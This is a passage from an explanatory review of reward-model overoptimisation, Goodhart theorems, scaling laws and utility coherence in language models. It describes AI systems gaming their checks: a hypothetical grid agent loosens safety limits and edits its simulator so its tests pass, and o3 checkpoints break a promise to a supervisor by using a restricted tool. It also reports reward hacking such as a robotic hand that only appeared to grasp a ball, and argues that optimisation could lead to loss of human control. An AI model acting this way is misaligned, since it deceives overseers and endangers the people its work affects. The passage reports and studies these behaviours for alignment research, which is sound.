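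The accuracy a reward model needs also depends on how many responses the system chooses from. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) analyses a system that writes N responses and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Suppose a bad response turns up about once in N attempts and the reward model is right about everything else. If the model's average squared error is 0.0001, it can overrate the bad response by √(N × 0.0001). This error is 0.1 when N is 100 and 1 when N is 10,000, which is the whole range of the reward. The bad response appears in about 63% of batches, and the system picks it whenever it has the highest score.

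*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) splits a bound on regret into two parts, the reward's error on the data and a "coverage factor" that measures how well the data cover the behaviour training could lead to. If rewards are bounded, the error is too, but the coverage factor can be arbitrarily large.

Some errors do no harm. As the previous section explained, adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't affect comparisons between them. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) notes that it doesn't change the best policy either.

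### One mistake in the wrong place

Besides the tradeoff proxies covered earlier, Cross and colleagues studied proxies that match true utility in almost every state of the world. They scaled both the proxy and true utility from 0 to 1. They call a proxy "catastrophic" if expected true utility falls to its lowest possible value as optimisation pressure grows without limit, whatever method the system uses to maximise the proxy.

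In one example, an AI system controls two railway switches as two trains approach a junction. Each train can go straight on or turn. Turning one train causes a delay, and turning both causes a crash.

| Which trains turn | True utility | Proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both (crash) | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The proxy is exactly right about three of the four states, but a system that maximises it will crash the trains. With 20 switches there would be about a million states, and a proxy could be right about all but one of them and still lead to the worst state. Cross and colleagues prove that if no state is perfect (has a true utility of 1), there is always a catastrophic proxy with only one error.

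If people consider some states perfect, a catastrophic proxy has to be wrong about all of those states as well as the worst one, because otherwise the system could settle in a perfect state. If 100 out of 1,000 states are perfect, the proxy must be wrong about at least 101 of the 1,000. (The theorem requires true utility to take at least three different values.) This seems more hopeful, but partly because the definition of "catastrophic" is so demanding. A proxy that was wrong only about the worst state, and gave it a 1, would rank it equal to the perfect states, so the system might choose any of them, including the worst.

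When states vary continuously, no test based on sampling can exclude catastrophic proxies. Suppose developers require the proxy to be within 0.01 of true utility in 99.99% of randomly sampled states. Cross and colleagues prove that a catastrophic proxy can pass this test, or any stricter one of the same kind. They start with the true utility function and add a thin spike at the worst state, where the proxy jumps from 0 to 1. They then make further changes so that the proxy is highest only at the spike. If the spike is thin enough, a random sample will almost never land on it. If the developers knew which state was worst, they could check it directly, but the spike could then be right beside it, where true utility is almost as low.

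If a proxy is within 0.01 of true utility in every state, maximising it loses at most 0.02 of true utility, because at worst it overrates the chosen state by 0.01 and underrates the best state by 0.01. *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic* acknowledges that a condition like this would exclude the worst proxies, but argues that nobody could feasibly enforce it, because a change in one tiny region can violate it.

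### How much information would safety require?

Marklund and colleagues measure accuracy by the number of bits of information about people's preferences that a proxy contains. To say what counts as a catastrophe, they compare the system with two baselines:

- The contemporary value is the best expected true utility from a policy chosen with no information about the environment or people's preferences. Such a policy is useless but harmless, like the robot in an earlier section that moves at random and falls over.
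- The primordial value is the best expected true utility when a highly capable system maximises a reward chosen with no such information, such as the output of an untrained reward model.

In the situations they consider, nearly all conceivable outcomes are worth about 0 on a scale from −1 to 1. The primordial value is therefore close to 0, while the contemporary value is much higher. They choose a safety threshold between the two and call any expected true utility below it catastrophic. This definition is milder than Cross and colleagues', which requires the worst possible outcome.

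Their main theorem says that a proxy that keeps expected true utility at or above the threshold must contain at least this many bits:

(1/p) × D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2)

V† is the safety threshold, V̄ is the primordial value, and σ̄ is the standard deviation of true utility when a system maximises the uninformed reward. D is the KL divergence between two biased coins that land heads with the two probabilities shown. Each outcome has a probability that a capable system could bring it about if it tried, averaged over the environments the system might be in. The attainability, p, is the highest of these averages.

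In their simplest model, every outcome is either safe (value 1) or unsafe (value 0), and the σ̄ term isn't needed. Suppose 1% of outcomes are safe, uninformed policies lead to safe outcomes 90% of the time, and the threshold is 0.5. The divergence is 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.99), or about 2.33 bits. If a capable system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being able to bring about any given outcome, the proxy must contain at least 2,330 bits. A choice between two responses provides at most one bit, so supplying those bits would take at least 2,330 comparisons.

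Most of that total comes from dividing by p. The proxy must identify many safe outcomes, about 1,000 in this case, so that the system can probably attain at least one, since it may have no way to bring about any particular one.

Marklund and colleagues apply this to a coding agent that manages the software for an electricity grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the agent loosens the limits. It then changes the simulator so that the code still passes. The looser limits reduce the number of outages but create a risk of a catastrophic blackout. The designers could forbid both tricks, but there are too many others to list in advance.

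In this example, an outcome is the full record of what the agent will observe, including prompts, data and logs. Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes. If identifying a safe outcome takes one terabyte, the list needs a million entries and the threshold is 0.5, the proxy must contain about 4 × 10¹⁸ bits. Eight billion people making one comparison per second would need about 16 years to provide that much information.

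The result depends heavily on these rough estimates. If V̄ + σ̄/2 were 0.001 instead, a list of a million entries would require only about four million bits, or half a megabyte, which developers could easily collect. The theorem doesn't establish which figure is more realistic. Developers also needn't get all the information from comparisons, since ordinary writing reveals a lot about what people want.

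The theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of any other. Marklund and colleagues relax this in a second theorem, where outcomes belong to known groups and all the outcomes in a group have the same value. The proxy then needs a list of safe groups rather than a list of safe outcomes. They argue that this list would be about as long, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. This is plausible for groups of nearly identical records, but not for broad groups. For example, a capable system could almost always find some way to keep the lights on without hurting anyone, so if the proxy could identify that whole group as safe, its list could be very short.

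A system with limited capabilities can be useful with far less information. Marklund and colleagues call this Goldilocks' law. They start with a random choice among the best uninformed policies and shift it towards policies with higher proxy scores, using a KL penalty to limit the shift. However few bits are available, some proxy and some level of optimisation pressure give a higher expected true utility than the contemporary value. This requires only that the starting policies sometimes differ in true utility.

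The proof uses a proxy that is almost entirely random noise, plus a trace of true utility. Slightly favouring higher-scoring policies makes good policies a little more likely on average, while the effects of the noise cancel out. If the system instead searches for the highest possible score, it will mostly find outcomes where the noise is large. So a proxy that is useful when optimised lightly can be catastrophic when optimised hard. The theorem doesn't specify how much optimisation is right, and the gain it guarantees may be tiny.

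### Would training find the bad proxies?

The four main results make different assumptions about how the system optimises, and they reach conclusions of different strength.

| Result | Measure of accuracy | Assumption about optimisation | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skalse and colleagues | Correct ranking of policies | Any change that raises the proxy is possible | Some such change lowers true utility, unless the proxy is trivial or equivalent |
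| Fluri and colleagues | Average error on the data | The system finds the best policy for the reward model, with or without a penalty | Some reward model with a low error leads to high regret, if the data rarely include the behaviour of some bad policy |
| Cross and colleagues | Share of states where the proxy is right | Optimisation pressure grows without limit | Some nearly perfect proxy leads to the worst state |
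| Marklund and colleagues | Bits of information about preferences | The system knows its environment and finds the best policy for the proxy | Any way of building a proxy with too few bits is catastrophic on average |

The main objection to the first three results is that they prove only that a bad case exists, without showing that it is likely. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Fluri points out that deep learning often does better than the worst case. Cross and colleagues describe their spiked proxy as not particularly natural, and expect the most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned.

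Marklund and colleagues' result goes further because it covers every method of constructing a proxy from too little information, rather than one unlucky proxy. They treat people's preferences as unknown, average over the possibilities, and show that no such method can be safe on average. But the result relies on the strongest assumptions, which are that values are independent across outcomes or groups and that the system finds the best policy for its proxy.

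*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) distinguishes the largest error a proxy makes on any policy from the error that training encounters. The two can be very different. Suppose a proxy scores a terrible answer at −5 when its true utility is −10. The error is large, but training would never lead to that answer because others score higher. What a training method finds depends on how it searches and for how long.

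One could estimate how likely a catastrophic proxy is by assuming that training tends to produce simpler functions. *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic* warns that the answer would then depend on the programming language used to measure simplicity, and that choosing a suitable language can make the probability of catastrophe arbitrarily high or low. A useful estimate would need a measure of simplicity that matches how real learning algorithms behave.

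The essay *But exactly how complex and fragile* argues that learned values are probably much closer to human values than hand-written ones. Someone writing down human values might forget to say that consciousness is good, just as someone describing a face might forget to mention nostrils. Modern machine-learning systems also represent faces imperfectly, but the faces they generate usually look like faces. This is a good reason to expect learned rewards to be right about typical cases. However, maximising a reward is less like generating a typical face than like searching all possible images for the one that a face detector scores highest.

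Ordinary training is also a limited search. In reinforcement learning, a language model is rewarded only for responses it produces. A response with a probability of one in a trillion has only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing in 100 million samples, so training is unlikely to find a thin, isolated spike in the reward. It can more easily exploit broad errors, such as a preference for long or flattering answers, because each small step towards them earns a little more reward. The spike in Cross and colleagues' proof is therefore a poor model of what usually goes wrong today, but a more powerful search could find narrower errors.

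Skalse and colleagues recommend using a learned reward to train a policy in a safe, controlled setting, then testing that policy before deploying it. They don't assume that training will avoid the reward's errors, because reinforcement learning is unpredictable and a system's behaviour can change suddenly when it discovers a better way to score. Testing requires developers to judge one policy's behaviour, which is easier than showing that the reward is accurate for every policy the system might have learned.

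## How does true performance change as optimisation increases?

The theorems in the previous section show that maximising a proxy can lead to bad outcomes, but not how often or how soon this happens. To measure that, researchers need a true reward they can calculate. They can write one down for small artificial environments, but for language models they usually use a large reward model in place of people, which is a weaker test.

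### Rise and fall in small environments

Karwowski and colleagues ran experiments in grids, grids with a cliff, branching trees, and environments with random transition rules. In each environment they drew two random reward functions and treated one as the true reward. They blended the two in different proportions to make ten proxies at different distances from the true reward. For each proxy they increased the optimisation pressure in steps, by allowing the policy less and less randomness, and recorded the true reward of the policy calculated at each step.

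The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 such curves, and small falls were more common than large ones. Designers don't choose rewards by blending random numbers, so this figure doesn't estimate how often real proxies fail. Within the experiment, proxies further from the true reward tended to produce larger falls and earlier peaks. Agents that discounted future rewards more heavily had slightly smaller falls. The number of states made no clear difference, so the experiment gives no sign that the effect fades in larger environments, although all the environments tested were tiny by practical standards.

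### Why the true reward turns down

Karwowski and colleagues explain the fall with geometry. As in the previous section, each policy is a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The possible policies fill a polytope, a shape with flat faces and corners, and the corners are policies that never act at random. Expected return is a weighted sum of these frequencies, so a reward function corresponds to a direction in this space, and a policy's return rises the further it moves in that direction.

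Suppose the cleaning robot can clean the kitchen, clean the hall or wait. Its policies fill a triangle, and at each corner the robot always takes the same action. The true reward is 1 for the kitchen, 2 for the hall and 0 for waiting. The proxy swaps the rewards for the two rooms, giving 2 for the kitchen and 1 for the hall.

| Stage | Kitchen | Hall | Waiting | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
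| Start | 20% | 20% | 60% | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| No waiting left | 80% | 20% | 0% | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Highest proxy reward | 100% | 0% | 0% | 2.0 | 1.0 |

At first, the fastest way to raise the proxy is to replace waiting with cleaning the kitchen, which also raises the true reward. When no waiting is left, the policy has reached an edge of the triangle. It can then raise the proxy further only by moving along that edge, which shifts time from the hall to the kitchen and lowers the true reward.

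If the two rewards point less than 90° apart and the policy starts inside the polytope, optimising the proxy always raises the true reward at least until the path hits a face and has to turn. The true reward can fall after the turn only if the angle between the two rewards is larger than the angle between the proxy and a line perpendicular to the face. In the example, these angles are 60° and 30°. If the proxy gave 2 for the kitchen and 3 for the hall, the angles would be about 11° and 19°, and the robot would end up always cleaning the hall, which is the true optimum.

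A larger environment has many faces, and true performance may start to fall each time the path turns. Each turn also points the path further from the proxy's direction, so the risk grows as optimisation continues. Real training algorithms follow the steepest path only roughly, but Karwowski and colleagues expect most of them to behave similarly.

### Replacing people with a gold model

Measuring the same curve for a chatbot would take a huge number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead treated the scores of a "gold" reward model as the truth. This model had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) and had been trained on human ratings. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels, and optimised a language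 model against each proxy.

They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, which keeps the response with the highest proxy score out of n. Best-of-n has a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n from the original model, which is about 5.9 for 1,000 responses. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gold score R, measured from the starting policy's average:

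Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. With a higher α, true performance improves faster at first, and with a higher β, it starts to fall earlier.

For best-of-n, the gold score is αd − βd². It peaks at d = α/(2β), where the slope, α − 2βd, is zero and the score is α²/(4β). At twice that distance, the whole gain is gone. The table shows the curve for the made-up values α = 1 and β = 0.2.

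| Responses sampled | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 150 | 4 | 2 | 1.20 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 22,000 | 9 | 3 | 1.20 |
| 24 million | 16 | 4 | 0.80 |

With these values, sampling 22,000 responses is no better than sampling 150. Losing the whole gain would take about 200 billion responses, so best-of-n is fairly safe in practice, if only because searching this way takes so much computation.

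For reinforcement learning, the same method puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the start, because its slope becomes infinite as d approaches zero.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from results with up to 1,000 responses, and it still held when they tested it on up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a lower β, so their gold scores peaked later and higher. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, whatever their size. The researchers found no simple formula for the effect of data.

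Gao and colleagues also added a KL penalty in some of the reinforcement learning runs. At a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the policy's proxy score but not its gold score. It only made the policy stop moving away from its starting point sooner, as ending training early would. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

KL divergence was also a poor way to compare methods. Reinforcement learning needed far more of it than best-of-n for the same improvement, since a policy can change in many ways that don't affect the reward. When the researchers plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a slightly higher peak gold score.

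As explained earlier, independent, normally distributed errors can't cause such falls in true performance. Gao and colleagues think the main cause is responses unlike those in the proxy's training data.

### The same pattern without a reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that direct preference optimisation (DPO) also has this problem, even though it has no separate reward model. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC. GPT-4 then judged how often the model's summary was better than the one in the dataset.

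As the models moved further from their starting point, this win rate generally rose and then fell. When the penalty on moving was weak, the win rate peaked after only about a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model deteriorated soonest, while the largest showed little or no decline under IPO. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well. A quadratic in d, the shape they had found for best-of-n, fitted about equally well, so the exact shape of the curve is less certain than the rise and fall itself.

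Rafailov and colleagues argue that performance declines because the comparisons don't constrain how often a policy gives unrated responses. Suppose a chatbot starts out giving two responses equally often, and raters are evenly split between them. Any policy that keeps the two equally likely fits the ratings perfectly, even one that nearly always gives a third response that nobody rated. In a toy environment with one rated pair of action sequences, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

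### How much improvement can the data support?

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply the formula for data that the earlier work lacked. In their model, the true rewards of possible responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Any given response suits a given prompt with probability p. The designer has M comparisons between responses and limits the policy's KL divergence to K. The average gain in true reward over the starting policy is then at most

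σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Only the smaller of the two terms matters, and each comes from a short argument.

- **Divergence:** The starting policy chooses without knowing the rewards, so the reward it gets is normally distributed. A standard inequality then limits the gain to K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. This limit is tightest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).
- **Data:** M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and on average at most 2pM of these suit the prompt. The comparisons give no information about any other response, so choosing one gains nothing on average. The gain can't exceed the expected best of about 2pM random draws, which is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

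Suppose p is one half, so that 2pM equals M. The data then limit the gain to about 3.7 standard deviations with 1,000 comparisons and about 4.3 with 10,000. To double the 3.7 limit, the logarithm has to be four times as large, which requires 1,000⁴ comparisons, or a trillion. When data are the bottleneck, doubling the gain requires raising the number of comparisons to roughly the fourth power.

Aouad and colleagues conclude that the KL divergence budget, K, should grow in line with log(pM). Ten times as much data justifies raising K by only about 2.3, which for best-of-n means sampling about ten times as many responses. A smaller budget wastes some of the data, and they warn that a larger one risks over-optimising the proxy.

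That last warning doesn't follow from the theorem, which sets an upper limit on the gain but doesn't imply that performance will fall. If the proxy equals the expected true reward given the comparisons, as in the proof that this limit can nearly be reached, further optimisation stops helping but never does harm. Performance falls only if the proxy has worse errors than that, as trained reward models tend to have.

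To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and sampled up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold score across all sample sizes. The table shows how well different formulas fitted these peaks for the smallest proxy, with 1 meaning a perfect fit.

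| Peak gain grows with | Fit, exact labels | Fit, noisy labels |
|---|---|---|
| √(log M) | 0.992 | 0.951 |
| log M | 0.990 | 0.954 |
| √M | 0.803 | 0.775 |
| M | 0.571 | 0.537 |

The experiment clearly rules out the last two formulas, so returns from extra data diminish steeply. It barely distinguishes the first two for this proxy, although the square root of the logarithm fitted better for larger proxies. The difference matters for extrapolation. If the gain were proportional to log M, doubling the gain from a thousand comparisons would take a million comparisons instead of a trillion. The fitted curves also include a constant that the bound doesn't have. The fourth-power rule therefore rests more on theory than on measurement.

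Aouad and colleagues acknowledge that the gold scores weren't quite normally distributed, and that they haven't tested the law with human preferences or by training a policy. Choosing among existing responses can't produce the new kinds of response that reinforcement learning may find.

Other things about a proxy matter besides the number of comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) used language models to judge pairs of short stories, then trained story-writing models on the verdicts. One judge agreed with the gold model on 79.2% of test pairs partway through its own training and on 82.3% later, but the earlier version's verdicts produced the better writer. Rafailov and colleagues had likewise found no link between a DPO model's accuracy on comparisons and its win rate among models of the same size. Both results fit the previous section's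 point that the location of a proxy's errors matters as well as their average size.

Raychev and colleagues also found that the weakest penalty they tried gave the highest gold rating. Those runs may have ended before the rating peaked, so the result doesn't contradict the earlier falls.

### A gold model is also a proxy

Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their method is that it measures the gap between the proxy and the gold labels, but not the gap between those labels and what people want. They mention a robotic hand trained on human feedback that learned only to appear to grasp a ball. A gold model trained on the same feedback would probably have given this behaviour a high score.

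In the story-writing experiment, results can depend heavily on the choice of gold model. Raychev and colleagues trained their gold model to predict which of two Reddit stories had more votes, and it was right 79% of the time. In one run, the proxy's rating of the writer rose from 1808 to 1972 while the gold rating fell from 803 to 502. The ratings work like chess ratings, so by the gold model's standard the earlier version would win about 85% of comparisons with the later one.

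In seven of eight set-ups, the gold model also favoured writers trained by judges that answered directly over writers trained by judges that reasoned first. When the researchers asked a different model to compare stories from two of these set-ups, it preferred the direct judges' writers in only 42 of 80 cases, close to chance. In one set-up, the version of the writer that the gold model rated highest began 94% of its stories with the same line, which a model comparing two stories at a time can't detect.

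*Rubric Dropout* (2026) partly defends gold models by pointing out that a judge's fixed bias, such as always scoring a little too high, shifts its whole curve by the same amount, so it can't make the gold score fall while the proxy score rises. But biases can also change. A gold model trained on human stories may become less reliable as the writer's stories grow less like them, so part of a measured fall could be the gold model's error.

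The experiment does not reveal errors that the proxy and the gold model share. If both overrate flattery, both scores rise as the chatbot becomes more flattering. Such errors are likely, because the proxies learn from the gold model's labels and often come from the same model family.

One remedy is to use several judges and check them against people. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer medical and scientific questions. The reward came from a language model that checked each answer against a rubric, a list of points a good answer should cover. They evaluated the results with three leading models from different companies, which agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with each other.

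When training used a weak model as the checker, the reward kept rising while the three judges' scores levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate test of medical answers, the trained model's score rose until step 200, then lost a quarter of that gain by step 450. With a stronger checker, the HealthBench score was still rising when training ended.

Even then, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges who did not preferred the model from before training. Training had made the answers more complete, which the rubric rewarded, but also less accurate, less concise and less relevant. A gold score based on the same rubric would have shown only the improvement.

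## Do trained AI systems maximise utility at all?

The experiments in the previous section show that optimising a proxy can lower true performance. Many of the earlier theorems assume more extreme optimisation, in which the system finds the best possible policy for its proxy. Training may instill a different goal or none, and it always stops short of the best policy. Philosophers also dispute the main argument for thinking that capable systems must maximise some utility function.

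### Being rewarded and wanting reward

In standard reinforcement learning, a policy has no access to the reward when it chooses an action. The training procedure uses the reward afterwards to adjust the policy. People pursue things they will never observe, such as fame after death, so a policy could also pursue reward without observing it, provided it had some concept of reward. *Utility ≠ Reward*, an essay adapted from a 2019 talk, therefore goes too far in concluding that reward can't be the policy's goal because nothing can pursue what it has no direct access to.

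The essay compares training to evolution. Evolution selected humans for replication, yet few people care about replication itself. If they did, donating sperm and eggs would be far more popular. People want related things, such as a family or a legacy. Heavy optimisation can also produce something that has no goals, such as a bottle cap.

Suppose engineers train an agent to reach the exit in mazes where the exit door is always red, then test it in mazes with blue doors and red objects. The agent might still find the exit, fail completely and walk into walls, or head skilfully for the red objects. "Reach the exit" and "reach red things" earned the same reward in training, so the reward couldn't determine which goal the agent learned. The essay draws on joint work with Skalse, Evan Hubinger and Chris van Merwijk, in which a "mesa-optimiser" is a goal-directed system produced by an optimisation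 process. Even a perfect reward could produce a mesa-optimiser with the wrong goal, and a flawed reward needn't produce a system devoted to exploiting the flaw.

Some researchers go further and argue that reward only strengthens whatever computation came before it, and doesn't state a goal. Suppose the owner presses a button to reward her robot each time it puts rubbish in the bin. At those moments the robot's network is processing rubbish and bins, so training strengthens its tendency to find rubbish and throw it away. Seizing the button would bring more reward, but training has never strengthened any plan involving the button.

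This argument is weaker for language models, which learn about rewards and graders from text before reinforcement learning begins. If a model reasons about what the grader will reward and its answer scores well, training strengthens that reasoning too.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards, which the paper calls reward-seeking. This is usually hard to detect, because a model that follows its grader and one that follows its developers' intentions act alike whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended.

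The researchers therefore gave two copies of a model opposite beliefs. They trained one copy on invented documents in which a grader rewards finishing the task at all costs and company leaders want honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and faced a task it couldn't complete without that tool. The models were intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3, from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. The table shows how often they broke the promise.

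| Stage of o3's training | Documents: grader rewards completion | Documents: grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap between the two copies grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. On tests of coding style, the models also sided more with the grader against users or developers as training continued, though the trend varied between tasks. The models' behaviour changed much less when the conflict was between two other authorities.

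A shorter account of the work, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), describes a late version of the model that was asked for a random odd number. A stray block of data next to the request described a grader that rewards even numbers, and the model answered 4.

Reward hacking alone doesn't prove that a model is seeking reward. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model may skip difficult software tests out of a narrow habit, without reasoning about reward. But reward hacking and reward-seeking seem to be related. When the team applied its method to a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to hack rewards, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

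These results make it hard to argue that trained models never come to aim at reward. They don't show whether the models value the grader's approval for its own sake or pursue it for another reason, such as avoiding modification. They also provide little evidence about released models, which, unlike these, go through safety training.

### Must a capable agent maximise expected utility?

A system that doesn't pursue its reward might still maximise some other utility function. A well-known argument holds that any sufficiently capable system will:

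- An agent that violates one of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms can be led through a series of trades that leaves it worse off for certain.
- A sufficiently capable AI system will avoid such losses.
- It will therefore satisfy the axioms, and so behave as if it maximised expected utility.

"Money pumps" support the first premise. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If it holds C, it will pay a penny to swap it for B, another to swap B for A, and a third to swap A for C. It then has C again but is three pennies poorer. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson requires that the agent know in advance what choices it will face, so that the loss results from its preferences rather than its ignorance.

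The money pump for Completeness is less convincing. Suppose an agent owns a painting and has no preference between it and a bundle of old letters. It also has no preference between the letters and the same painting with a scratch, although it prefers the intact painting to the scratched one. It could swap the painting for the letters, then the letters for the scratched painting, and end up worse off. But its preferences don't require the second swap. It can keep the letters by following the rule "never choose anything worse than an option I have already turned down".

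This rule protects the agent from every money pump for Completeness. It also never makes the agent act against a preference, as long as the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* cites a formal version of the rule by Petersen (2023). An agent might also keep what it has. *Why Not Subagents?* gives the example of an agent that won't swap an anchovy pizza for a mushroom one, or vice versa, and notes that this needn't leave it worse off.

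Critics reply that the rule gradually completes the agent's preferences. Once the agent has turned down the intact painting, it always chooses the letters over the scratched painting, as if it had preferred them all along. This is true, but which gaps in its preferences the agent fills depends on the offers it happens to receive, so nobody could have predicted its choices from one fixed ranking of the objects.

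*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* notes that Gustafsson also uses Completeness in his arguments for the other axioms, so they are affected too. Continuity has a further problem. An agent with the "Safety First" attitude described earlier would pay a penny to remove a one-in-a-billion risk of a death, and the same penny to remove a risk a thousand times smaller. These payments may seem excessive, but they aren't a guaranteed loss, because the agent gets the lower risk it paid for.

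The second premise is doubtful as well. Company boards face strong competition, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. If three directors rank plans A, B and C in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB, a majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Boards survive because few people are in a position to exploit this, and voting has other advantages. Avoiding every inconsistency can also take too much computation. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Camara (2022) showed that for a large class of utility functions, no practical amount of computation is enough to make choices that fully comply with the axioms, so an agent with such a utility function has to approximate.

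A weaker version of the argument is more plausible. Developers and competition will tend to remove inconsistencies that harm a system's performance in situations it actually meets. But even the original conclusion wouldn't imply that a system maximises the proxy used to train it, because the axioms don't restrict which utility function an agent has. One can describe a robot that only twitches as maximising a utility function that rewards twitching.

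### Training never fully succeeds

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, criticise what they call the Objective Satisfaction Assumption, the belief that a trained model really does maximise the objective its developers specified. They divide the model's shortfall from the best possible score into three parts:

- **Approximation error:** the best policy may be one that a network of this size can't represent.
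- **Estimation error:** the training data are only a limited sample of the situations the model will meet.
- **Optimisation error:** training stops before it finds the best settings for the network, often deliberately, to save computation.

None of the three can be negative, so the assumption holds only if all of them are zero, and in practice none is.

Maier and colleagues see a trained system's failure to maximise its proxy as a cause for concern, even though it means the system can't do everything a perfect maximiser would. The objective already differs from what the developers want, and the trained model also differs from the objective. They argue that under strong optimisation the combined mismatch will plausibly make the system work against its developers' intentions, and that for capable agents this could end in an irreversible loss of human control. Since nobody can calculate in advance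 where the harm begins, they want developers to limit optimisation on principle, by stopping training early or restricting the size of the model.

The three errors don't all have the same effect. Optimisation error can be protective, which is why their remedies include stopping training early. Estimation error is more worrying because it changes what the model learns to aim at. In one of their examples, a vision model learns to recognise insects partly by the leaves behind them, and fails when an insect appears against an unusual background. More training on the same pictures wouldn't correct this.

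Their claim that harm is the plausible default is less well supported. It depends on the mismatch having a heavier tail than true utility. They infer this from the number of ways a system can depart from what people want, but there can be many possible errors without any being extremely large. Kwa and colleagues' measurements, described earlier, suggested light-tailed errors in two reward models. Uncertainty about where the danger begins is a good reason for caution, but it isn't evidence that the worst case is the most likely.

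### Do language models' choices fit a utility function?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for utility functions in 23 language models. They wrote 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and repeatedly asked each model which of two it would prefer. They then gave each outcome a normally distributed utility with mean μ and variance σ², and chose the values that best fitted the answers:

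P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable is below the number in brackets. For example, if the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x 84% of the time.

Larger models had firmer preferences, and fewer of their preferences were circular, as when a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. In the largest models, less than 1% of sampled triples were circular, compared with the 25% that coin tosses would produce. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models and become more coherent as the models get larger.

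Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) object in *Incoherent Values?* that fitting a function to a fixed list of choices is too easy a test. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They took 100 of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes and had a language model write six variants of each, three better and three worse in a single respect, giving seven versions from least to most desirable.

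The team compared every version with 30 other statements, 20 times each. A model passed a comparison if it never chose the statement less often as the statement improved.

| Model | Passed without reasoning first | Passed with reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped every model, but the largest model did worse than the middle one. A single dip from 50% to 48% counts as a failure, so the percentages don't measure how many individual choices were incoherent. However, a statement that wins every comparison in all seven versions passes automatically. The test still casts doubt on the claim that coherence simply grows with scale. Preferences also depend on the setting, since *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that models ranked countries differently in different deployment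 contexts.

A utility function that predicts a model's answers well may not influence anything else the model does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, and these correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a supposed competition. They were told that if their entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model had ranked high in some cases and low in others.

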